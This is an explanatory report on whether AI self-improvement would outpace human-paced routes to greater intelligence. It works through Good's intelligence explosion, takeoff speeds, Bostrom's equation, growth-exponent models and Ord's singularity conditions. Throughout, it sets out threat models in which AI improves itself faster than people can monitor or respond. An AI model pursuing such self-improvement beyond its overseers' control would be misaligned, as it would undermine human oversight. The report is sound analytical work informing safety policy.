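# Whether AI would improve itself faster than slower, human-paced routes to greater intelligence

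## The claim and the terms it uses

People may one day create minds much more capable than any human mind today. They could build artificial intelligence (AI) that helps to build better AI, or they could select or edit human genes, develop drugs for the brain, implant electronics in it, organise groups of people better, or copy a human brain into a computer. Some people have long argued that AI would improve fastest. An AI system that improves AI works on software, which takes little time to change, test and copy, whereas a person with better genes has to grow up before contributing to the next improvement. On this view, most of the other routes would give society years to notice and react, but AI might not, so a rise in intelligence too quick for people to manage would most likely come from AI.

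### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to put to work designing a better one, in a lecture at IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher Nick Bostrom reprints that version in *Superintelligence* (2014) and treats it as perhaps the first statement of the idea's essentials.

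Good calls a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has done much to spread the idea, ends its quotation just before that proviso in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good's 1965 paper opens with the view that human survival depends on building the machine early.

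The argument gives a reason to think that a better machine would be possible, but it doesn't establish how much better the machine would be or how long it would take to build. The argument also doesn't depend on machines. In 2014 a participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in the discussion under *SRG 4*, replaced "machine" with "person" throughout. In this version, improving people is an intellectual activity too, so an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and so on to an explosion. Others in the group thought this version worked about as well as the original. One of them said both versions had a gap, because making a greater intelligence may take resources that the maker lacks, just as a wasp far cleverer than all other wasps still could not build a computer.

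If the argument works equally well for people and machines, it gives no reason to expect AI to improve faster. The case for AI has to rest on further facts about how long each improvement takes on each route and how hard it is to make.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. A student who works hard gets better at chemistry, but studying doesn't change the design of the student's brain. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on an online forum that hosted much of this debate, applies the same distinction to the whole human species. Humans have made enormous progress by passing on knowledge and tools, but the entry classes this as non-recursive self-improvement because people today have much the same brains as people fifty thousand years ago.

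The distinction is less sharp than that. Writing and the scientific method made people better at finding things out, so some of humanity's gains have fed the next ones. The strength of that feedback matters. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster to use (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 6*). Google's staff search the web too, for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so the change saves them 0.05% of their time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop would take a very long time to have a noticeable effect. If Google's products also drove its employees to work and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff close to 10% more productive, and the effect would start to be noticeable. The LessWrong entry therefore goes too far when it says each recursive step yields exponentially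 more than the last, because the feedback can be weak.

An improvement loop is the full cycle from one mind to a better mind that can take over the work of improving. Its generation time is how long one round takes, and its gain per round is how much ability rises in that round. In a September 1998 mailing-list post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew roughly the following contrast between two kinds of loop. Human enhancement has two stages, in which people improve a technology and the technology then improves people. An AI that works on itself needs only one. Yudkowsky had written guides to enhancing intelligence by neurosurgery but still expected AI to reach greater intelligence first, because the surgical methods needed years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be fully effective.

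Early writers often had in mind a "seed AI", a modest program built to rewrite its own architecture until it became a powerful one. The LessWrong entry predicted that neural networks, which learn from data and whose inner workings aren't written by hand, would have a harder time improving themselves. Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. They contribute to AI progress mainly by helping to write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. The machine route therefore means raising intelligence by having AI systems design, train or improve AI systems, whether or not any of them rewrites itself.

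### The routes, and two ways of dividing them

This report compares the machine route with five others. Genetic selection picks out embryos whose genes predict higher intelligence, and genetic editing changes the genes themselves. Drugs alter the chemistry of an existing brain. Implants, or brain-computer interfaces, connect a brain directly to a computer. Better organisation raises the ability of a group, through communication, incentives or ways of pooling information, without making its members cleverer. Brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and using the scans to build a computer model detailed enough to think as that brain does. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives Bostrom's own list, which covers the same six routes under five headings because it groups genes and drugs together as "biological cognition".

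The argument divides these routes by what each round of improvement has to wait for. A route is human-paced if its rounds must wait for people to grow up, heal, learn, take part in tests or reorganise. This division does not match the one between electronic and biological routes.

| Route | Is the improved mind electronic? | What a new round waits for |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Wholly | Designing, training and testing a new system |
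| Brain emulation | Wholly, though modelled on a living brain | Scanning and modelling at first; later, changes to software |
| Implants | Partly | Surgery, healing, learning to use the device |
| Genetic selection and editing | No | A child growing up |
| Drugs | No | Trials on people |
| Organisations | No, though their tools often are | People agreeing on new ways of working and learning them |

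The mismatch is clearest with implants. The chip may improve as quickly as any other chip, but its owner still needs an operation and then months of practice. In a short talk in 2007, Yudkowsky used implants to explain Good's idea. People with better interfaces design the next generation of interfaces, and the people who use those design even better ones. This is a true improvement loop, but it runs at a human pace even though part of it is electronic. He called an AI rewriting its own source code the "purest case" of Good's idea.

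Dividing the routes by hardware is also less informative than it seems, because nearly all of them would count as electronic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. He observed that advances in computer hardware drive the first three directly and biology indirectly.

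Emulation starts as a human-paced route and becomes a software one. Until the first emulation runs, progress depends on laboratory work with microscopes and brain tissue. After that, the mind is software. MIRI imagines an emulation running at a million times normal speed, which would fit about eleven and a half days of thought into each second. (The FAQ gives 31 years, but that would take a speed-up of a billion.) Writers have classed emulation both ways. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* lists it among the routes that could produce a gradual rise, while Bostrom, in Grace's summary, expects improvement to get easier once human-level emulations exist, because editing software would replace expensive scanning. An argument that machines outpace people therefore doesn't by itself show that emulation belongs with the slower, human-paced routes.

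### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The speed matters because it limits how people could respond. In a fast takeoff, they could do little beyond carrying out existing plans. A moderate one would leave time for emergency measures and hurried negotiation, and a slow one would let societies write laws and replace those that failed.

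Other writers divide the scale at different points. The LessWrong entry calls a takeoff "hard" if it lasts minutes, days or months and "soft" if it lasts years or decades. Takeoffs of six months and three years are both moderate on the first scale, but on the LessWrong scale the six-month takeoff is hard and the three-year takeoff is soft. Two people can therefore expect a takeoff of the same length and still disagree about whether it will be fast.

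A takeoff is measured from human-level intelligence, so it could last a week even after decades of gradual progress, and a sudden arrival at human level could be followed by a long, slow climb. If "takeoff" applies only to AI, then "a fast takeoff would come from AI" is true by definition. For the claim to be worth arguing over, we have to ask of every route how long it would take to get from today's most capable minds to minds far beyond them, and whether people could keep up.

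Whether people can keep up with a takeoff depends on their response time, which is how long they need to notice a change, agree on what to do and carry it out. A takeoff is "too fast to manage" if it is shorter than the response time, and this threshold need not fall at the edge of any of Bostrom's bands. A moderate takeoff of eight months could be too fast for an international treaty but slow enough for a company to switch off a data centre.

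### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The machine route has a shorter generation time than the human-paced routes.
2. The machine route meets lower engineering barriers at each round. An engineering barrier is a technical obstacle to making, testing, undoing or copying a change to a mind, as distinct from a legal or ethical one.
3. The rounds of the machine route keep yielding gains, well past human level.
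4. Human-paced routes leave people time to respond, and the machine route may not.

Conclusion: if intelligence rises too fast for people to manage, the rise will most likely come through AI.

The premises about generation time and engineering barriers are independent, though easy to confuse. Embryo selection might become routine and still take twenty years to produce an adult scientist. A change to a computer program can take a second to make and be wrong nine times out of ten. The machine route needs both advantages for its rounds of improvement to be quick and to succeed often enough to matter.

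The claim depends mostly on gains continuing from one round to the next. A loop with very short rounds and rapidly shrinking gains reaches its ceiling sooner than a slow loop does, and then stops. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the return on using intelligence to create more intelligence as an open question, to be studied with evidence from economics and evolution. The premise about response time is a claim about institutions as much as technology. In a recent version of it, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI-driven change will force major decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them.

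The conclusion is a conditional comparison, not a prediction of whether or when a fast takeoff will happen. It also allows for one route to speed up another. MIRI suggests that biological enhancement or implants might bring on an intelligence explosion sooner, because smarter people would be better at solving the hard problems of AI. In that case, human enhancement would start the process, but its final speed would depend on the machine route.

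### Who holds it and who doubts it

Yudkowsky has defended versions of the argument since the 1990s. *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, promises to explain why developing AI is easier than enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky also holds the starkest view of takeoff, predicting that progress "should either flatline or blow up", because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The LessWrong entry on recursive self-improvement quotes this prediction. MIRI's FAQ describes a superintelligence that acts much faster than humans can respond. Bostrom, who models the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of the problem, is more guarded and thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but a slow one is possible.

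The best-known doubter is the economist Robin Hanson, who expects many small improvements spread across the economy. In *Fund UberTool?*, an essay from a long debate with Yudkowsky, he argues that bursts of mutually improving tools usually run out quickly. The futurist Max More, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically superintelligent. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, thinks faster thought would soon be held back by slower processes in the world, a view that Grace reports alongside her own. Grace found Bostrom's case for faster over slower takeoffs weak, partly because developers would probably have used up the easy sources of improvement, such as buying more computers or having the system read the internet, on the way to human level. *Critique of Superintelligence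 Part 2* calls it absurd that AI research could go from below human level to far above it within days, since science and engineering do not work on such timescales.

These objections concern how fast AI would improve itself. Someone could accept all of them and still think AI would be a faster route than genes, drugs or implants. But the objections cast doubt on the step from "faster than the alternatives" to "too fast for people to manage".

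## What sets the speed of a self-improvement loop

The speed of an improvement loop depends on how long each round takes and how much it gains. Suppose two loops each gain 10% a round, but the slow one takes 25 years per round, roughly a human generation, while the fast one takes six months. Over 50 years, the slow loop completes two rounds and reaches 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21 times its starting level. The fast loop completes 100 rounds and reaches 1.1^100, or about 13,800 times its starting level.

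To keep up, the slow loop would have to multiply ability by about 117 in each of its two rounds. If the fast loop gained only 1% a round, it would reach 2.7 times its starting level in 50 years, and the slow loop could match it by gaining 65% a round.

Short rounds help only while the gains continue. If the fast loop gains 10% in its first round and half as much in each round after that, it reaches about 1.21 times its starting level after three years and never passes 1.22. The slow loop reaches about the same level after 50 years and goes higher in its third round.

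*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes an extreme case of diminishing returns, the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI's return grows only as the logarithm of its effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back about 6.908 units. If it adds those to its next effort, it gets back 6.915, and further reinvestment barely raises the return.

Yudkowsky's paper also gives a physical example of how much generation time can matter. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. The reaction could not sustain itself without these late neutrons, so the total number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give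 the same 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi's team let the reaction run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, which would have taken 1.4 seconds at the faster pace. The same arithmetic applies to any loop, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI would behave like uranium.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's model of takeoff puts the speed of improvement in a single fraction:

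rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system smarter, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort brings only a small gain. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

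Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out two cases in which effort is the sum of a fixed outside contribution and one proportional to the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, stays constant, a system twice as smart improves about twice as fast, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence eventually rises by about the same amount each year.

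Benthall writes that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence. This seems too harsh, since Bostrom expects diminishing returns eventually on most routes, according to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*. But as Grace notes in reconstructing the argument, Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff needs recalcitrance to stay fairly low from crossover to superintelligence.

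Benthall thinks self-improvement would get harder, because an AI that only rewrites its own code soon runs out of ways to predict the world better. Its calculations can't become more accurate once they are perfect, its hardware limits its speed, and new data have to come from outside. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show how close they are, so a system could improve a great deal before reaching any of them.

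More effort doesn't always bring faster progress. Grace compared government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how well the technologies performed. Funding and performance were surprisingly weakly related, and some of the performance curves were almost straight. This was a quick look at one field, but it is a reason not to assume that a surge of interest in human-level AI would speed up research in proportion.

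The equation has no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, as Benthall also points out. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers a similar complaint from the computer scientist Ernest Davis by quoting Bostrom, who offers the equations "for illustration only". In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, though he adds that physical limits on computing would prevent this.

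The equation also has no term for generation time, which is a bigger gap when comparing routes. Bostrom has to add separately that the time children take to grow up limits the pace of genetic enhancement, however low its recalcitrance.

### The growth exponent

Economists often describe feedback of this kind with a more exact formula:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, r, determines how strongly current ability affects that rate. When r is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate, so ability grows by the same percentage every year. When r is below 1, ability keeps rising but the yearly percentage falls. When r is above 1, the percentage rises, and the formula gives infinite ability at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The table compares four loops that all start by improving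 at 10% a year.

| Growth exponent | Time to double | Time to reach 100 times the start | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 180 years | Growth continues at an ever lower percentage |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 46 years | Growth continues at the same percentage |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 18 years | Ability becomes infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 9.9 years | Ability becomes infinite after 10 years |

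The four loops take similar times to double, so someone watching only the first doubling would find it hard to tell them apart.

Even with an exponent above 1, the singularity can still be far off. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the formula for exponents close to 1 and found that the closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes. A loop that starts out growing 10% a year would reach it in 100 years with an exponent of 1.1 and in 1,000 years with an exponent of 1.01. After 50 years, the loop with an exponent of 1.01 would be only 14% ahead of an ordinary exponential.

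In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains how AI research could have an exponent above 1. Recent models usually let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work, and λ (at most 1) represents the strength of this effect. Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, and β represents how quickly the rest get harder to find, so with a constant number of human researchers, A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

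When AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Adding this feedback to the model gives a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If β is 0.9, the exponent is 0.8 and progress slows in percentage terms. It is uncertain which case applies. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) report an estimate that efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates only if this number is above 1, and the estimate's range is 0.4 to 3.6.

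Ord points out that this model has a growing workforce of equally intelligent researchers, because the software runs more copies of the same researcher on the same chips. Ord treats the result as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making each copy smarter.

### Why separate rounds matter

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI developer usually has to finish training a new system before that system can do much to improve the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, and a continuous formula describes them well. A round of AI improvement may take months or years, so the formula fits it less well.

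With a growth exponent of 2, the difference is large. If ability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the continuous formula gives infinite ability after one year. Suppose instead that improvements arrive only at the end of each year, and that each round adds the square of present ability. Ability is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than three million after five. It grows very fast but never becomes infinite, because the loop completes only finitely many rounds by any date and each round adds a finite amount.

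To reach infinity by a definite date, a loop would have to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. Ord proves that this happens if, and only if, the loop meets two conditions:

- **The generation times add up to a finite total.** Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total eventually exceeds any number.
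- **The gains add up without limit.** They don't have to grow. A loop that adds 1 each round meets this condition, and so does one that adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. A loop whose gains halve each round does not.

Ord's Zeno condition, named after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes, is that infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time. His boundlessness condition is that ability grows without limit over those rounds. A singularity requires both, which Ord illustrates with two loops. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies ability by 2 to the power of present ability. This loop has no singularity, because the total time is infinite. In the second, the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the rounds shrink very slightly faster, so their total time is finite and ability reaches infinity within it.

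These examples also show that a singularity has little to do with speed in the ordinary sense. If both loops start at an ability of 1, the loop without a singularity completes its fourth round after about two years, when its ability is a number with 620 digits. The loop with a singularity takes about a century to reach infinity. After 50 years its ability is only about 70, even though each round would by then have to take far less than a trillionth of a second. For someone worried about losing control, the first loop is the greater concern.

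The theorem also explains why doubling time, a common measure of AI progress, can be misleading. A loop's doubling time is its generation time divided by the number of doublings in each round, so a loop that doubles ability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. In the earlier example with yearly rounds, the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to about one month in the fifth, even though every round still takes a year. People could inspect each system for a year before the next arrived, although the next might be a thousand times more capable and unlike anything they had tested.

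Growth can thus be faster than exponential without having a singularity. In a loop with separate rounds, this normally happens when the percentage gains keep growing but the rounds cannot get arbitrarily short. Continuous formulas allow it only in narrow special cases. Moravec found one by making the rate of improvement proportional to ability multiplied by one plus its logarithm, which gives an exponential of an exponential. Ord thinks something similar could happen if AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number.

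### Shrinking rounds and a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once AI systems did the research that makes computing cheaper. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

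In Solomonoff's model, human researchers alone halve the cost of computing every four years, and adding an equal number of AI researchers would shorten this to two years. The size of the AI workforce depends on spending and on how much computing power a dollar buys, which the workforce increases. With both effects combined, the workforce's growth rate depends on the square of its size, a growth exponent of about 2.

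In Solomonoff's model, the date of the singularity depends on spending, but not very strongly. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much computing capacity as the entire human computer science community has, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half. Solomonoff did not expect literally infinite growth, but he did expect the workforce to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

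The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how fast computing power rises with knowledge. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if it rises with the square of knowledge. Moravec derived the square from the modest assumption that more knowledge makes each computer better and also increases the number of computers.

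A limit on how short a round can get also removes the infinity from Solomonoff's series. With a minimum of one month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but the sixth takes a month instead of three weeks. At the end of the fourth year, when the original series reaches infinity, ability is 64 times its starting level. It then doubles every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,100-fold a year.

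The floor on round length rules out a singularity, but the loop can still be fast. Once rounds reach that floor, its speed depends on the gain per round. If each one-month round added 10% to ability instead of doubling it, ability would multiply by about 3.1 a year. If each round added the same fixed amount, ability would rise linearly.

### How short the rounds can get

The machine route contains many loops, with generation times that range from seconds to decades in Ord's examples. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving the methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, might take decades, at least as long as a human generation.

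Davidson and colleagues give a similar range of times. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, though developers could refine an existing model much faster. Producing improved chips in large numbers would take many months, and building new chip factories would take years. They expect anyone who wants fast progress to start with the quickest loops and turn to slower ones as the gains from the quicker ones run out.

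The fastest loops will probably stop producing gains first. Ord thinks an AI that kept redesigning its scaffold would soon stop improving unless the model inside it changed too. Davidson and colleagues say a sudden explosion needs both short delays and large gains per round, and it is not obvious that any loop has both. So the claim that AI has a shorter generation time than the human-paced routes is safest for loops that change only software. If continued progress needed new kinds of chip factory, AI would lose much of its speed advantage.

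Kevin Kelly's objection that slower processes would hold back faster thought also applies to self-improvement. Suppose a six-month round of improvement consists of three months of thinking and three months of training. The millionfold speed-up that MIRI imagines would cut the thinking to about eight seconds, but the round would still take three months unless the AI also found a way to train faster. MIRI accepts that an AI might have to wait for something such as a particle accelerator, and says people could then monitor and regulate its progress more easily.

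Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might go if each round of improvement takes some minimum time and ability has a ceiling. At first people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Finally, the gains shrink as ability approaches the ceiling.

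The ceiling might come from the physical limits of silicon chips, from neural networks as a design, from a lack of data, or from flaws in the AI that began the process. It could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. The explosion could be brief even if the ceiling were high, and a low ceiling would not necessarily make it safe. Ord worries about even a constant tenfold speed-up with no acceleration.

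Observers would struggle to tell which phase they were in. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% after that is faster than exponential but compatible with several futures. Since a singularity depends on what the loop does in the long run, no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

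### Comparing gains on different scales

Gains per round are much harder to compare than generation times, which can all be measured in months and years. The 50-year example assumes that a 10% gain can be measured on the same scale for people and AI systems, but nobody has such a scale.

Geneticists would probably report their gains in IQ points. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so someone with an IQ of 110 isn't 10% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. IQ is even less informative for machines. MIRI quotes Bostrom on an imaginary AI that has an IQ of 6,455 but might be only a collection of special tricks for solving IQ tests.

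AI researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency can double without the program learning to do anything new. Another popular measure is the evaluation group METR's "time horizon", which estimates how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Ord compares this to an engineer's measure of the average time between failures. If a machine's success rate on some job rises from 99% to 99.9%, the time between failures grows tenfold, and at 100% it becomes infinite. An AI could therefore have an infinite time horizon by never failing at one kind of office work, while still being bad at learning or invention.

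Even a single measure can support opposite conclusions. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used the history of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. But as Ord notes, the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially. The centre's argument works only if skill should be measured by ratings rather than odds.

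Whether a loop appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose that an AI scores 10, 100, 10,000 and 100,000,000 in four successive rounds, which is faster than exponential growth. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. Taking logarithms again, to base 2, gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Ord points out that taking logarithms doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because if ability becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Which of two loops gains more per round can still depend on the scale.

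In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked whether a computer that calculates twice as fast is twice as smart, or only smarter by being able to forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Another suggested measuring economic output instead. A third objected that professional sport earns a lot of money without being much of an intellectual achievement. Better data alone would not settle which route gains more intelligence per round, because the answer depends partly on how intelligence is defined.

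Some comparisons don't need a common scale. People and AI systems can attempt the same research problems, so we can ask how many years each route takes to get from solving one set to solving a harder one, though the answer applies only to those problems. MIRI also quotes a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that replaces general intelligence with programming ability. In that version, the particular skill that produces the next improvement keeps the loop going.

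This suggests comparing routes by how much each improvement speeds up the next. In Grace's example, a 10% faster search engine makes Google's next improvement arrive 1.0005 times as fast. In Solomonoff's series, each doubling of computer speed makes the next arrive twice as fast. Comparing these figures doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Nobody can yet calculate the figure for embryo selection, because no one selected as an embryo for higher intelligence has grown up to work on improving the technique.

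## Why software is easier to change than a brain

The argument's second premise is that AI faces lower engineering barriers than the human-paced routes. This matters because short rounds of improvement are of little use if most attempts fail and each failure does lasting damage. We can judge the premise by looking at what an engineer would want to do to a mind: read its present state, change it, test the change, undo a failure, copy a success, try many versions at once and run the result faster.

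### Seven operations on a mind

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects others. Its developers can read every weight exactly and can record all the network's activity while it answers a question, without changing the answer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them, and no instrument can read them all in a living person. Functional MRI, a common way to watch a brain at work, tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Algernon's Law*, a guide to raising intelligence by brain surgery, Yudkowsky (1996) suggested combining scans with people's spoken accounts of how they were solving a problem. But thinking aloud is a mental task, so it alters the brain activity the researcher wants to measure.

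Developers can set any weight in a neural network to any value, though they usually leave this to a training algorithm. The algorithm calculates, for every weight at once, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the network's errors, then adjusts all the weights and repeats the process. Nobody can do this for the connections in a brain. A drug spreads through most of the brain, and an electrode affects only the tissue around it. Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* describes an even less direct method. Surgeons would find an emotion that uses the desired ability and continuously stimulate its location in a child's brain, hoping that constant use would make the growing brain devote more neurons to that ability. Other abilities would lose neurons, and Yudkowsky saw practically no way to predict which.

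After changing a network, a developer can test it on thousands of questions within hours. People take longer to test, partly because they differ so much from each other. A simple trial would need about 400 people taking a drug and 400 taking a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point rise in IQ. Two copies of a network can be identical except for one change, so a developer can detect small effects with less testing. Harm to a person may also take years to appear. Yudkowsky's plan would have left electrodes in chimpanzees for a year before anyone tried them on a child.

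AI is also hard to test, because intelligence has no agreed scale and a test reveals only the faults it covers. A system might pass every test of programming and mathematics but be worse than its predecessor at judging which research is worth doing. Its developers might need months of real research to find out.

If a change to a network fails, developers can go back to the saved version. This matters most over a long series of changes. Suppose a programmer and a surgeon each want to make ten improvements in a row, and each attempt has a 90% chance of working. The programmer reloads the saved version after every failure and needs about 11 attempts on average. If each failure does permanent damage, the surgeon has only a 35% chance of making all ten improvements without one. But reloading a saved version doesn't undo what the faulty system did while it was running, such as deleting a company's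 records.

Software's biggest advantage over a brain is that it can be copied. A network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, and the copy has everything that the original learned. By contrast, an operation that improves a brain has to be repeated for each new patient, who then has to learn a profession separately. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky cites a "ten-year rule" that nobody excels in a field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies at 4 but took another 13 years to write outstanding ones. *Algernon's Law* suggests cloning people with exceptional abilities, but notes that the abilities may not be genetic and that cloning takes time.

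A developer with enough chips can also try many variants at once, keep the best and delete the rest. If only one change in a hundred helps, a developer who tries a thousand can expect about ten good ones. A hospital could treat a thousand volunteers at once, but about 990 of them would gain nothing or be harmed.

Finally, faster chips can make a network think faster without any change to its weights. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip carries out billions of steps. But a network may need a huge number of steps for a single thought, so it doesn't necessarily think millions of times faster than a person. Speed also can't replace every other ability. Yudkowsky's chapter quotes Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

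### Yudkowsky's case for building a new mind

Yudkowsky had practical reasons for his early preference for AI. In 1999 he told a mailing list that anyone could speed up AI with a desktop computer, a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine) and an excellent mind, while speeding up quantum computing took a big, expensive laboratory. AI also suited volunteers, who could combine hundreds or thousands of separate efforts. His argument is weaker in one respect now that companies train the leading models in enormous data centres. But a student with a laptop can still try out an idea on a small network, which has no equivalent in brain surgery.

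*The Plan to Singularity* shows how much weight Yudkowsky put on this. It estimates when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first:

| Technology | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Useful work from people whose brains surgeons modified in childhood | 2030 |
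| Brain emulation | 2040 |

Yudkowsky's plan favours AI, although AI doesn't come first in this list, because extra effort and money would bring its arrival forward more easily than that of emulation. His target of 2010, and preferably 2005, was far too early, and he has since called everything he wrote before 2003 obsolete.

The plan also gives a reason to expect AI to be good at improving AI. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a large brain area for vision but none for computer code. An AI could have the equivalent of a visual cortex for code. An enhanced person would have no comparable advantage in altering brains, because evolution never prepared people for that task.

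*Algernon's Law*, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, proposes that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without a drawback, it would probably have appeared and spread already, so any easy improvement still available probably has one.

The rule has large exceptions, as Yudkowsky accepts. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but these drawbacks matter less now that many people have plenty to eat and can have a Caesarean. Evolution also favoured whatever left more descendants, so changes that would make people better scientists may not have spread. And designers could combine changes that are harmful alone but correct each other's side effects, whereas evolution would need eons to assemble such a combination. The rule makes easy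 gains unlikely but doesn't rule out difficult ones. No such rule applies to AI, because researchers have been looking for improvements for only a few decades and could easily have missed some simple ones.

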